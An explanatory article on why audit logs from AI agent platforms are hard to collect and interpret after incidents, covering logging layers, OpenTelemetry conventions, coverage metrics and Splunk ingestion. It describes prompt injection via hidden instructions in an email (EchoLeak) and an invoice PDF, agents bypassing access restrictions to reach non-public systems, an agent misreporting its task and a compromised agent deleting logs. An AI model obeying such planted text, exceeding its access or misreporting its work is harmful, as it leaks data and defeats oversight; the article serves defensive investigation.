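# Security Audit Logs of AI Agent Platforms: Why They Are Hard to Collect and Interpret After an Incident

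## What investigators need from an agent's logs

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. Companies run agents on agent platforms such as Claude Cowork, ChatGPT with Codex, or Microsoft Copilot Studio. When an agent leaks data, breaks into a system or follows an attacker's instructions, investigators depend on the records that the platform and the systems around it made at the time. Security teams have long investigated ordinary software this way, but agents are harder to investigate because their actions depend on a model's output, which in turn depends on text the agent encountered while running.

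Such incidents have already happened. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes two. In one, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached non-public files. In the other, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The piece concludes from these incidents that a policy on what an agent may do does not prove what the agent did.

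### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop between the model and a harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before producing its next output. In Codex, the context includes definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, a description of the file and network permissions, the current working directory and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. If the model produces a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Anthropic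 documents the same cycle for its coding agent, Claude Code.

In Bolin's example, a user asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model outputs a shell command that prints the file, and the harness runs it and adds the file's text to the model's context. Anything in that text, including a sentence that a stranger put there, can then influence the model's later actions. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each result adds more text to the context.

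There may be no single party that holds an agent's whole context. The Codex harness supplies most of it from the user's machine, but OpenAI's server controls the system message, which has the highest priority. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of agents, where it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw because the test tasks, the harness and the model provider each contribute part of the input. The context also changes during a long task. Once it passes a certain length, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and the model continues from that list.

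### Audit logs, debugging logs, transcripts and SIEMs

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines a log as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets. Each entry in a log contains information about one event. Organisations keep logs to tune performance, record what users do and investigate malicious activity, among other purposes, and what an entry contains depends largely on the purpose.

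An audit log records who did what, to what and when, so that someone can check it later. The *audit log* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires little more than a chronological record of system activities. One definition in NIST's *audit trail* entry is stricter, requiring a record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around a security-relevant transaction from beginning to end. An agent's log can easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

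Splunk, which makes a widely used log-search product, distinguishes audit logs from system logs by purpose in its guide *Audit Logging*. Audit logs serve accountability, while system logs hold errors, performance data and service statuses for debugging and for monitoring a system's health. If an agent's email tool fails, an engineer needs the error code and the time the call took, while an investigator needs to know which account sent the message, to whom, and on whose authority. The engineer can also keep one entry in a hundred, or delete everything once the fault is fixed, and lose little, but the missing entries may be the ones that recorded the incident an investigator is trying to understand.

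*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) observes that teams that monitor AI systems treat logs and traces as operational telemetry. Evidence, however, has to survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, which requires proof that nobody has changed it and a documented history of who has held it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore argues that platforms should design audit records as evidence from the outset rather than simply label existing logs as compliance records.

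A transcript is the full sequence of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results in one agent session. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, and found the transcript to be the richest single source of evidence. But a transcript is not automatically an audit log. OpenClaw, for example, stores its transcripts as ordinary files in the user's home directory, on the same machine where the agent runs commands.

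Investigators rarely want to search each machine separately, so organisations gather their logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as software or a dedicated appliance that collects, centralises and analyses log data for cyber security. Analysts use it to raise alerts about unusual activity and to query stored records after an incident. A SIEM covers only the systems that send it logs. In the directorate's example, an organisation that forwards data from ten of its twelve directory servers has a blind spot on the other two.

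### The questions an investigation must answer

Several groups have proposed what a record of an agent incident should contain. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, while *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. Their proposals and those in the Infosecurity Magazine piece can be summarized as seven questions.

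| Question | What the records must show |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | A unique identity, an owner, and the model and software versions |
| For whom? | The person, schedule or other agent that started the task, and every hand-over after that |
| With what permissions? | The account and access rights behind each tool call, and any human approval |
| What had it read? | The context, including web pages, emails, stored memory and messages from other agents |
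| What did it do? | Each tool call, with its arguments, result and time |
| What changed as a result? | The state of files, accounts and outside services before and after |
| Why did it act? | The context, the model's written reasoning, and the instructions and settings in force |

Even the identity of the agent can be hard to establish. An agent may act with a user's own permissions or through a separate account, and several agents may share one account. Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of the identity behind every tool call, because without it an investigator cannot tell badly managed permissions from deliberate evasion of access controls. Delegation makes this harder. Tallam describes a chain in which a person instructs a planning agent, which instructs a second agent, which calls a tool. Existing authorisation software typically keeps only the most recent caller and loses the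 person who started the chain.

The way an agent's permissions are used can also differ from the way they were designed. An agent may have access to twenty tools but use only two. A company may have intended a human to approve each risky step but then let the agent run without interruption. Pustozerova and colleagues would record both the design and the practice, because a person who approved faulty code plays a different role in an incident from one who was never asked.

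An agent's own log often omits the effects of its actions. If an agent runs a script, the tool call contains the command, but the altered files and outgoing data may appear only in the records of the operating system or of another company's service. Ezell and colleagues suggest recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after its use. They also note that screenshots from a browsing agent may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

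Responsibility for an agent's action depends on how closely the action followed from the user's request. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started on its own, and those whose origin can't be determined. They also separate the full transcript from the part the user could see, which matters when a company asks whether an employee knew what the agent was doing.

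Few agents justify records this complete. The Infosecurity Magazine piece would require less logging for an agent that summarises public documents than for one that can move money or change production systems. That seems right, although the company must then judge each agent's risk correctly before an incident.

### Why a list of actions is not enough

An investigator can usually find out why an ordinary program did something by reading its code. If a payroll program emails a payslip to the wrong person, the code contains the rule that selected the address. The program will normally repeat the mistake when given the same input and the same stored data, so the investigator can watch it happen.

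An agent's harness is ordinary code too, but it explains only how a tool call ran after the model produced it. The choice of call depended on the model, which has no readable rule for that case, and on the context at that moment. To see how this affects the traces left behind, Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks, copied the disk after each one and compared successive copies. Depending on the context, the same request for a reminder could create a scheduled job or change a text file of periodic tasks. An investigator who looked only for scheduled jobs would miss the change to the text file. Even after fixing every setting under their control, they could not make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run. They attribute this to random sampling of the model's output, small differences in the assembled context, and varying responses from outside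 services.

Agents differ from conventional software in degree. Pustozerova and colleagues concede that none of the traits they list is unique to agents, and conventional software can also behave unpredictably when it depends on timing or outside data. In the OpenClaw experiments, only model-generated content varied between runs. Configuration files, credential stores and directory layouts stayed the same, so established forensic methods still work on part of the evidence. The study covers one product on one operating system and leaves out main memory and network traffic, so the share of evidence that stays the same may well differ elsewhere.

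EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues reviewed the public advisories but could not establish why the agent complied. The model may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have told them apart and complied anyway. They write that to find out, investigators would need the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning, and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

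A list of actions can also mislead because each action may be permitted on its own. Tallam describes an agent that reads a confidential file and later sends a message to an outside address. The agent's permissions allow both steps, but together they leak the file. To recognise the leak, an investigator has to know that text from the file was in the agent's context when it sent the message.

### Four points at which evidence can fail

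Investigators may lack usable evidence because an event was never logged, or because its record was later deleted or altered, cannot be linked to other records, or cannot be interpreted.

The most serious example of a record that was never made is the context, which the agent assembles for each query to the model. OpenClaw does not save it, so investigators have to approximate it from transcripts, memory files and settings that may have changed since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in AI systems by how quickly it disappears, and put the context second, after the working memory of the processors that run the model. The context usually disappears once the request ends unless someone logs or intercepts it at the time, so the decision to keep it has to come before the incident.

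Existing records may be deleted before anyone looks for them. OpenClaw writes a separate runtime log, and its clean-up routine deletes log files more than 24 hours old. In the Australian case, the agent reached the files on 18 June, and the government agency concerned heard about it on 10 September, twelve weeks later. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that intruders also delete or modify logs to hide their activity, and Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent may do the same. Gruber and Hilgert offer a check for OpenClaw that works only while the runtime log survives. A tool call that appears in that log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript.

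Even intact records are hard to link when they share no identifier. OpenClaw's runtime log lists the tools available to the model at the start of a run but does not include the session's name. Gruber and Hilgert matched the log to the session by time, which is reasonable on a quiet test machine but much less reliable when many sessions start at once. There are more mismatches across a whole organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions logs that use "src_ip" in one system and "sourceAddress" in another for the same field, and logs from different time zones.

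Even with good records, investigators can fail to work out what happened. Some entries are too low-level to be informative. Pustozerova and colleagues contrast a log of a click on a region of a web page with one of a click on the "approve" button. In other cases each entry is clear but the cause is not. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose agent begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, hidden instructions in the agent's input or a change of model could all produce that behaviour. The firm has the logs and the document store, but only the model's provider can examine the training data. Fuller records would rule out some of these causes but might still leave more than one, because the model's output is partly random. Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee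 a unique explanation.

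## The records an agent platform produces

The information an investigator needs is spread across several logs, written by different programs and held by different companies. A hypothetical case helps show how the logs differ.

An accounts clerk asks a desktop agent to check a folder of supplier invoices against the company's purchase orders. One invoice is a PDF that came as an email attachment, and an attacker has hidden a sentence in it telling the reader to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent reads the PDF, opens the customer file in the same folder, pastes the list into an email and sends it through the company's mail connector. A connector is a link between the agent and another service. The agent then reports to the clerk that the invoices match.

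Traces of this task could appear in five layers of records.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who usually holds it | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | The harness and the model's provider | The customer and the provider, separately | Which model acted, and when? |
| Harness events | The harness | The customer's log store, the platform or the user's machine | What did the agent do, for whom and with whose approval? |
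| Tools and connectors | The service that the agent used, or a gateway in front of it | Whoever runs the service or gateway | What did the agent do, and what changed as a result? |
| Administrators' changes | The platform's management software | The platform, with copies for the customer | With what permissions could the agent act? |
| Identity, cloud, network and device | Ordinary security and operating software | The customer and its suppliers | Which account acted, and what changed outside the agent? |

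### Model calls

Each turn of the agent loop begins with a request to the model. The harness can log the request when it sends it, and the model's provider can log it when it arrives. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, writes an `api_request` event for each request. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the event's fields, which include the model's name, the duration, an estimated cost and the number of input and output tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). If a request fails, Cowork writes an `api_error` event with the error message, a status code and the attempt number.

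In the invoice example, these events would show which model was running and when. The input-token count would probably jump after the agent opened a long customer file, because the file's text was added to the context. The events contain neither the context nor the model's output, so the jump would only suggest that this had happened.

The provider receives the full text of every request, but the customer may not be able to retrieve it. On the Claude Platform, where developers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the audit feed leaves out all interactions with the model, according to Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API*. A company that builds an agent there has to keep its own log of model calls.

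### Harness events

Everything that passes between the model and its tools goes through the harness, so the harness is the one layer that could record a whole session. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness in agents like OpenClaw keeps the whole exchange in one list of messages, which typically includes the model's intermediate reasoning.

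A saved copy of that list would answer most questions about what the agent read and did, but platforms tend to export a smaller record. Cowork, for example, has six main types of event.

| Cowork event | When Cowork writes it | Main fields of its own |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | The user submits a request | Length of the prompt; its text, if the company captures content |
| `assistant_response` | The model completes a response that includes text | The response text, if the company captures content |
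| `tool_decision` | Something or someone permits or refuses a tool call | Tool name, accept or reject, source of the decision |
| `tool_result` | A tool finishes | Tool name, success or failure, duration, size of the result; the arguments, if the company captures content |
| `api_request` | The harness queries the model | Model, tokens, cost, duration |
| `api_error` | A query fails | Model, error message, status code, attempt number |

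On a standard deployment, every event also includes session, organisation and user IDs, the user's email address, and the paths of any folders the user has connected. Content capture is off by default in current versions.

In the invoice example, the `tool_decision` event shows whether the clerk approved the email or a setting let it through. Its source field records whether the decision came from a standing configuration, a script that the company runs before tool calls, or a temporary or permanent approval by the user. In recent versions, a classifier, which is a program that sorts tool calls into acceptable and unacceptable, can also approve calls automatically. Anthropic documents four possible classifier verdicts: allow, block, no usable verdict, and unavailable. Cowork refuses the call in the last two cases. An investigator can therefore tell whether a call was refused because the classifier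 judged it unacceptable or because the classifier failed, although a check that fails partway through may also appear as "block".

When tool details are switched on, `tool_result` includes the tool's arguments, such as a file path or a search pattern. Cowork cuts each string in the arguments at 512 characters and the whole set at roughly 4,000, which leaves enough room for a recipient's address but far too little for a customer list. The event's listed fields give only the size in bytes of the result itself.

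Anthropic holds a fuller record for some customers. Its *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* says that companies on the Enterprise plan can retrieve transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions, including prompts, responses and tool calls, through a feature still in beta. The transcript shows more of the information the agent had, but the events reach the customer's own log store while the agent works, so they can trigger an alert. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* recommends the events for security monitoring and incident investigation, and notes that customers can run both in parallel.

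OpenAI delivers its records as files through the Compliance Logs Platform, which it announced in a December 2025 update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). Each file covers a window of time and uses the JSON Lines format (JSONL), in which every line is a separate structured record. In a sample script from OpenAI (2025), the customer requests a list of files for one event type after a chosen time, then downloads them one by one. The launch added logs for administrators' actions, user sign-ins and Codex use. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a data-transfer product, lists further types, including `CODEX_SECURITY_LOG`, `CUSTOM_AGENTS_LOG` and `CONVERSATION_MESSAGE_LOG`. An investigator who downloads only `CODEX_LOG` may miss a related sign-in or conversation.

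According to *Codex Enterprise Analytics and Compliance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026), a Codex compliance record includes the prompt, the generated response, the user, the workspace, the time, the model, token usage, and session and thread identifiers. That is more text than Cowork's events carry by default, but Vaughan's list does not include tool arguments, tool results or approvals. Those are more likely to survive on the user's computer, where the command-line version of Codex normally saves a "rollout" file. *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this as another JSONL file, with one line for each event in the agent loop. The company's security team may therefore have the prompt in its central store but need the employee's laptop for the tool and approval records.

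Microsoft organises its record around documents. A `CopilotInteraction` entry identifies the user, the application, the agent and its version, the model, and every resource that Copilot accessed to produce its response. For each resource, the entry lists a name, a location, a sensitivity label, the type of access (such as read or modify), and whether the access succeeded. The `XPIADetected` field marks a resource in which Microsoft's software found planted instructions, which Microsoft calls a cross prompt injection attack (XPIA).

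If the clerk had used Copilot, the entry could have named both the invoice and the customer file, and a positive flag on the invoice would point almost directly to the cause. A negative flag would be much weaker evidence, because the file could be harmless or the detector could have missed an attack. In either case, the entry would not contain the text of the prompt or response. Its `Messages` field holds only their identifiers and a flag for attempts to bypass the model's rules. In *Copilot Usage Data Isn’t Sufficiently Granular, but the aiInteractionHistory API Might Help*, Redmond points to a separate Microsoft interface that returns more granular information than the audit records.

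### Tool and connector logs

The service that receives a tool call usually keeps its own log. A mail service, for example, records the sender, recipient and time of a message whether a person or an agent wrote it. Some agent platforms also log calls in transit. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, which includes a gateway between agents and their tools. CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, can record each call that passes through the gateway and deliver the entries to storage the customer chooses, but the customer has to turn this on.

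AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* includes a complete log entry for a successful call to a tool that lists database tables. The entry contains the time, the caller's network address, the tool's name and a status code for success, but the fields for the arguments and the result contain only "REDACTED". In the invoice example, such an entry would show that the agent successfully called a mail tool, but not where the message went.

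The caller's identity is also easy to miss. In the sample entry, the standard CloudTrail identity field contains "anonymous", and the useful value appears further down, among details copied from the caller's access token. AWS advises customers to use an arbitrary identifier there instead of an email address. This helps protect privacy, but an investigator then needs the company's identity system to match the identifier to a person. Errors are recorded inside the response instead of in CloudTrail's usual error fields, so a routine search for denied requests could return nothing.

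AgentCore also produces operational data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* describes automatic session metrics for agents that run on the service, and a default set of data for its memory, gateway and built-in tools. All of this data goes to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring product, so an investigation may involve two AWS logs for one agent.

### Administrators' changes

Management logs record decisions such as enabling the connector that let the agent in the invoice example send email. Anthropic's activity feed covers events such as creating an access key, adding a member to a workspace and changing account settings. Microsoft logs operations with names such as `UpdateTenantSettings` and `CreatePlugin`, and OpenAI has an administrator audit log.

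AWS's sample log entry for the creation of a gateway records the account that made the change and shows that the session had not used multi-factor authentication. It also lists the role whose permissions the gateway would use and the client programs allowed to call the gateway. Asterisks replace the gateway's name and description.

An investigator can use such entries to work out what an agent was able to do on a given day, if the logs go back to the original set-up. The entries don't record whether the agent used those powers, and they cover only settings that the platform manages. If someone edits a file of standing instructions on the clerk's laptop, the agent's behaviour may change without any entry in the management log.

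### Identity, cloud, network and device logs

Agent platforms run on top of systems that companies were already logging before they had agents. An identity system records sign-ins and the tokens it issues. Cloud services record requests to their storage and databases. Firewalls and proxies record which machine connected to which address and how much data it sent. Security software on a laptop can record which program opened a file or started another program.

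The harness does not write these logs, so they can preserve effects that the agent's own events leave out. However, they identify accounts and programs, not tasks. When an agent works under the clerk's account, the mail service and the file store may attribute its activity to the clerk. A proxy log would show an encrypted connection to a mail service that the clerk uses all day. Lower-layer logs are therefore much better for checking the harness's record of events than for replacing it.

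### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Cowork sends its events by OpenTelemetry (OTel), an open standard for the format and transport of logs, metrics and traces. A trace represents one task as a set of timed operations, called spans, and each span has named fields, called attributes. In Claude Code, every user prompt starts a top-level span. According to Anthropic's documentation, each model request and tool call becomes a span beneath it, and each tool call contains two more spans, one for the wait for permission and one for execution. If the agent starts a second agent, the second agent's spans sit beneath the tool call that started it. An investigator can read the order and nesting of the work directly from the trace.

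Two products that both send events through OTel can still use different field names. OTel therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model inputs and outputs, metrics, model calls and agent operations. The conventions use the attribute `gen_ai.request.model` for the name of the requested model, while Cowork's events use `model`, even though they are sent through OTel. A search for one name will miss events that use the other unless someone translates between them.

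The conventions were still changing in 2026. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes the recent changes. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Version 1.40 added a span for document retrieval, and 1.41 split the span for starting an agent into two kinds.

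In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository so that they could develop independently. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions still had "Development" status and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Software that follows version 1.36 or earlier keeps the old names until someone opts in to the newer ones. Two agents in the same company can therefore both follow the conventions but use different names for the same provider.

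Stable names would make records easier to search and combine, but the planted sentence could still be missing from the log. A convention defines where a prompt or tool result goes, while the platform or its customer decides whether to record it.

### The invoice example, layer by layer

Suppose the clerk's agent works like Cowork with its default settings, so its events contain only metadata. The company also runs security software that logs file access on laptops. The layers would then record roughly the following.

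| Layer | Agent reads the invoice | Agent opens the customer file | Agent sends the email | What the record omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Model, time, token counts | The same, with more input tokens on the next call | Model, time, token counts | The context and the model's output |
| Harness events | A file-reading tool succeeded; size of the result; source of the approval | The same, with a different size | A connector call succeeded; source of the approval | File names, recipient, and all text read or sent |
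| Mail service | Nothing | Nothing | Sender, recipient, time; a copy in the sent folder | Why the message went out, and often that an agent sent it |
| Administrators' changes | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new; an older entry for enabling the connector | Any use of the connector |
| Identity | The clerk's earlier sign-in | Nothing new | Possibly a new token for the mail service | What the account did after signing in |
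| Device | A program opened the invoice | A program opened the customer file | A program made a network connection | Which request led to each action, and what text reached the model |
| Network | Encrypted traffic to the model's provider | The same | Encrypted traffic to the platform or the mail service | The content and the recipient |

The device log lists the files and the mail service's record shows the recipient, so an investigator can combine the two to establish the leak without help from the agent platform. The cause is harder to find because no row contains the planted sentence. That sentence survives in the invoice PDF if the clerk has kept it, but an investigator would need a reason to suspect that invoice among all the others in the folder.

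Recording more content does not always solve this. Claude Code has a setting that adds the output of some tools to its traces, up to 60 KB per attribute by default. But even with this setting on, it records no output when its file-reading tool returns a PDF or an image. The trace would therefore omit instructions in a PDF that it would have included if they were in a plain text file. A session transcript might fill the gap if it includes the PDF's text as well as the call that opened it.

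### Action coverage and record fidelity

A log can fail by omitting an action or by recording it without the necessary details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate measure for each failure. Both measures start from a list of the actions that matter to a company's policies, such as tool calls, file operations, outside requests and approvals.

Action coverage is the share of those actions that appear in the record at all:

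*action coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions*

Record fidelity looks only at the actions that do appear. For each one, the auditor lists the fields needed to reconstruct its effect and works out what fraction of them the record preserves. Fidelity is the average of those fractions:

*record fidelity = average of (required fields recorded ÷ required fields) over the covered actions*

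If relevant actions took place and the record contains none of them, both measures are zero.

The invoice example has three relevant actions: reading the invoice, opening the customer file and sending the email. Suppose an auditor needs six fields for each action: the time, the account, the tool, the arguments, the text read or sent, and the approval. Cowork's default events include four of the six for each of the two file actions. They include only three for the email, because Cowork withholds the names of the connector and its tool by default. Fidelity is therefore (4/6 + 4/6 + 3/6) ÷ 3, or 0.61. The table repeats the calculation for other records, including those from a version of the task in which all three tools are behind an AgentCore gateway.

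| Record | Invoice | Customer file | Email | Action coverage | Record fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork events, metadata only | 4/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Cowork events with tool details | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.83 |
| AgentCore gateway entries | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mail service, with the sent copy | absent | absent | 5/6 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.83 |
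| Cowork events with tool details, plus the mail service | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.89 |

The default events and the gateway entries have perfect coverage, but neither identifies the file that leaked or the person who received it. The mail service's one entry is as detailed as Cowork's best, but an investigator with only that entry would not know that the agent had opened two files first.

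Missing fields also limit which rules an auditor can check. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, an auditor cannot determine from the record whether anyone broke the rule, however many events the record holds. For example, if the clerk's company forbids sending customer data to outside addresses, an auditor can neither show nor rule out a violation from Cowork's default events, because they lack the recipient.

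The formula gives every required field the same weight, so a score doesn't show how important the missing fields are. In the last row of the table, two of the eighteen required fields are missing, the text of the invoice and the text of the customer file. The sent email makes up for the missing customer file text, but the invoice text explains the whole incident and counts no more than a timestamp. The score also depends on which fields the auditor requires. If the list included only the time, account and tool, Cowork's default events would score 0.89 instead of 0.61.

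Coverage is also hard to calculate after a real incident, because its denominator is the number of relevant actions that took place, which the investigator is still trying to find out. The number is known here because the example is invented, and a company can count the actions in a controlled test. Coverage is therefore more useful for comparing platforms in advance than for judging a log after an incident.

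Counting actions can also hide how they relate to one another. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record contains only the final email, it looks like an ordinary approved message. Nian and colleagues use separate measures for the phases of a task, such as retries and approvals, and for the chain of responsibility behind each action. They have not yet applied the full set of measures to a deployed system, and they offer no guidance on what score is good enough.

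Detailed logging need not make an agent noticeably slower. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a tool that intercepts each tool call before it runs. It records the tool's name, full arguments, output and time, along with the decision to allow the call, block it or refer it to a person. They report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Such a log would contain the planted sentence as long as the tool returned the PDF's text. It would also contain the customer list and the contents of every other file the agent opened.

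## How the records reach Splunk and similar tools

Security analysts usually search copies of these records in a SIEM such as Splunk, and a copy can be shorter than the original or arrive much later. During ingestion, the transfer of log records into the SIEM, software splits the records into events, gives each event a time and indexes the text for searching. Splunk's default settings suit a line in a firewall log better than an agent's record, which may contain a whole document.

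Either the agent platform sends each event soon after it happens (push), or software on the customer's side requests new records from the vendor at regular intervals (pull).

### Push: from Cowork to Splunk

Cowork sends its events in OTel's own network format, but Splunk's HTTP Event Collector (HEC), which receives events over the web, expects a different JSON layout. A company can connect the two with an OTel collector, a program that receives telemetry, converts it and forwards it.

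An administrator first enters a destination address and a credential in Cowork's settings. Cowork loads these settings when a session starts, so users may need to open a new session before it sends any events, according to *Anthropic Claude Cowork Telemetry (Beta)*, documentation from Panther, another SIEM vendor. A company that turns on the export during an incident may receive nothing from the session it is worried about.

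The OTel collector then batches the events, converts them to HEC's layout and queues them for Splunk. OpenTelemetry's *splunkhecexporter* documents the exporter that does this. By default, the exporter sends at most 2 MiB of log data per request and limits a single event to 5 MiB. It can retry failed requests and send Splunk a regular heartbeat event, which helps an analyst tell a period with no events from a broken connection. The heartbeat is off unless someone sets an interval.

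A wrong setting at this stage can remove most of the information from the records even though they still arrive. The exporter's `export_raw` option sends only the body of each record. In Panther's description of these events, the body is just the event's name, such as `claude_code.user_prompt`, and the user, session and tool are separate attributes. With that option on, Splunk would receive little more than the event names.

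Splunk's HEC is off by default, so an administrator has to enable it and issue a token for the sender. Some companies also send the records through a processing product before they reach the SIEM. Cribl's *Stop guessing what your AI did* (2026) describes using Cribl's software to rename fields, mask sensitive values and route Cowork's events to several destinations. An investigator then needs to know what that software changed, because the SIEM holds only the processed version.

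### Pull: the OpenAI Compliance Add-on

OpenAI stores compliance records on its own servers, and customers have to retrieve them. A team at Splunk built the OpenAI Compliance Add-on for Splunk, which automates the retrieval. An administrator generates an API key for the company's ChatGPT workspace, enters the key and the workspace's identifier in the add-on, and creates one or more inputs. Each input has a polling interval in seconds and a destination index, which is a named store of events in Splunk. At each interval, the add-on requests new data from OpenAI and writes it to that index.

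The add-on has two kinds of input. One retrieves conversations, canvases (shared documents), custom GPTs, projects and users. The other retrieves four types of log file: `AUDIT_LOG`, `APP_LOG`, `APP_AUTH_LOG` and `CODEX_LOG`. It omits two other types that OpenAI offers, `CODEX_SECURITY_LOG` and `CUSTOM_AGENTS_LOG`, which Fivetran's documentation includes. Sumo Logic's *ChatGPT Compliance Source* lists Codex security events and sign-ins among the records that this competing SIEM can collect. Two companies with identical OpenAI contracts could therefore hold different evidence because they bought different SIEMs.

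A pull collector has to track how far it has read. Cribl's collector for Anthropic's Compliance API, for example, pages through the activity records and saves its position between runs. The vendor keeps the records for a while, so a collector that fails can fetch them later. A push system is faster, but if the sender discards an event, there may be no other copy.

### From incoming text to searchable events

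Splunk first has to split incoming data into events. This is easy for HEC data because the sender can put each event in its own JSON object. According to Splunk's *Usage information and examples for supported HEC endpoints*, the Edge Processor, which filters data before indexing, treats each top-level object as a separate event.

Ordinary text files are harder to split into events. According to the *props.conf* reference for Splunk 9.3.13, Splunk splits text at line endings and then, by default, merges lines into larger events. It starts a new event at each line containing a date and ends any event after 256 lines. These rules suit a server log in which every entry starts with the time. In an agent transcript saved as plain text, a tool result might include an email with its own date line, and Splunk could start a new event in the middle of the result. The JSON Lines format largely avoids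 this problem because each record occupies one line.

Splunk next assigns each event a time, and for text files it looks for a timestamp in the event itself. An agent's record can contain many dates, including dates from documents the agent read, so Splunk could choose the date of an invoice instead of the time of the tool call. An engineer can prevent this by specifying the text that comes just before the correct timestamp. For HEC, according to an answer on Splunk's user forum, Splunk reads the time only from a field called `time`, which must contain the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The answer relies on a 2015 conference talk, so a company should test its own version.

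Each event also has a source type, a label that determines which rules Splunk uses to process it. The OpenAI add-on labels Codex logs `openai:compliance:codex_log`. The add-on's documentation lists `APP_AUTH_LOG` among the event types that an administrator can select, but its table of source types has `APP_LOG_AUTH`, with the label `openai:compliance:app_log_auth`. If the add-on uses that label, an analyst who goes by the first name and searches for `openai:compliance:app_auth_log` will find nothing.

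Finally, Splunk writes the event to an index. Companies often restrict access to the index that holds agent records because the records may contain employees' prompts. If a search returns nothing because the user lacks permission to search the index, Splunk does not log a warning by default, according to *limits.conf* for version 10.4.0. An investigator without permission may therefore wrongly conclude that the agent did nothing.

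### One tool call in Splunk

The invented record below, with most identifiers removed, shows a Cowork agent reading a text file. The field names come from Cowork's events, and the outer layout follows the examples in Splunk's *Format events for HTTP Event Collector*. In this example, the company has switched on tool details.

```json
{
  "time": 1785751212,
  "host": "laptop-114",
  "source": "claude-cowork",
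  "sourcetype": "claude:cowork",
  "index": "ai_agents",
  "event": {
    "event.name": "tool_result",
    "event.sequence": 14,
    "session.id": "5f0c22",
    "user.email": "clerk@example.com",
    "tool_name": "Read",
    "tool_use_id": "toolu_01A",
    "success": "true",
    "tool_result_size_bytes": 48211,
    "tool_input": "{\"file_path\":\"/contracts/terms.txt\"}"
  }
}
```

Splunk stores the contents of `event` as the event's text and treats the values above it as metadata. It normally extracts the other fields when someone runs a search, not when the event arrives.

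| In the JSON | Field in Splunk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `time` | `_time` | 3 August 2026, 10:00:12 UTC |
| `host`, `source`, `sourcetype`, `index` | The same names | As sent |
| `event.name` | `event.name` | `tool_result` |
| `session.id` | `session.id` | `5f0c22` |
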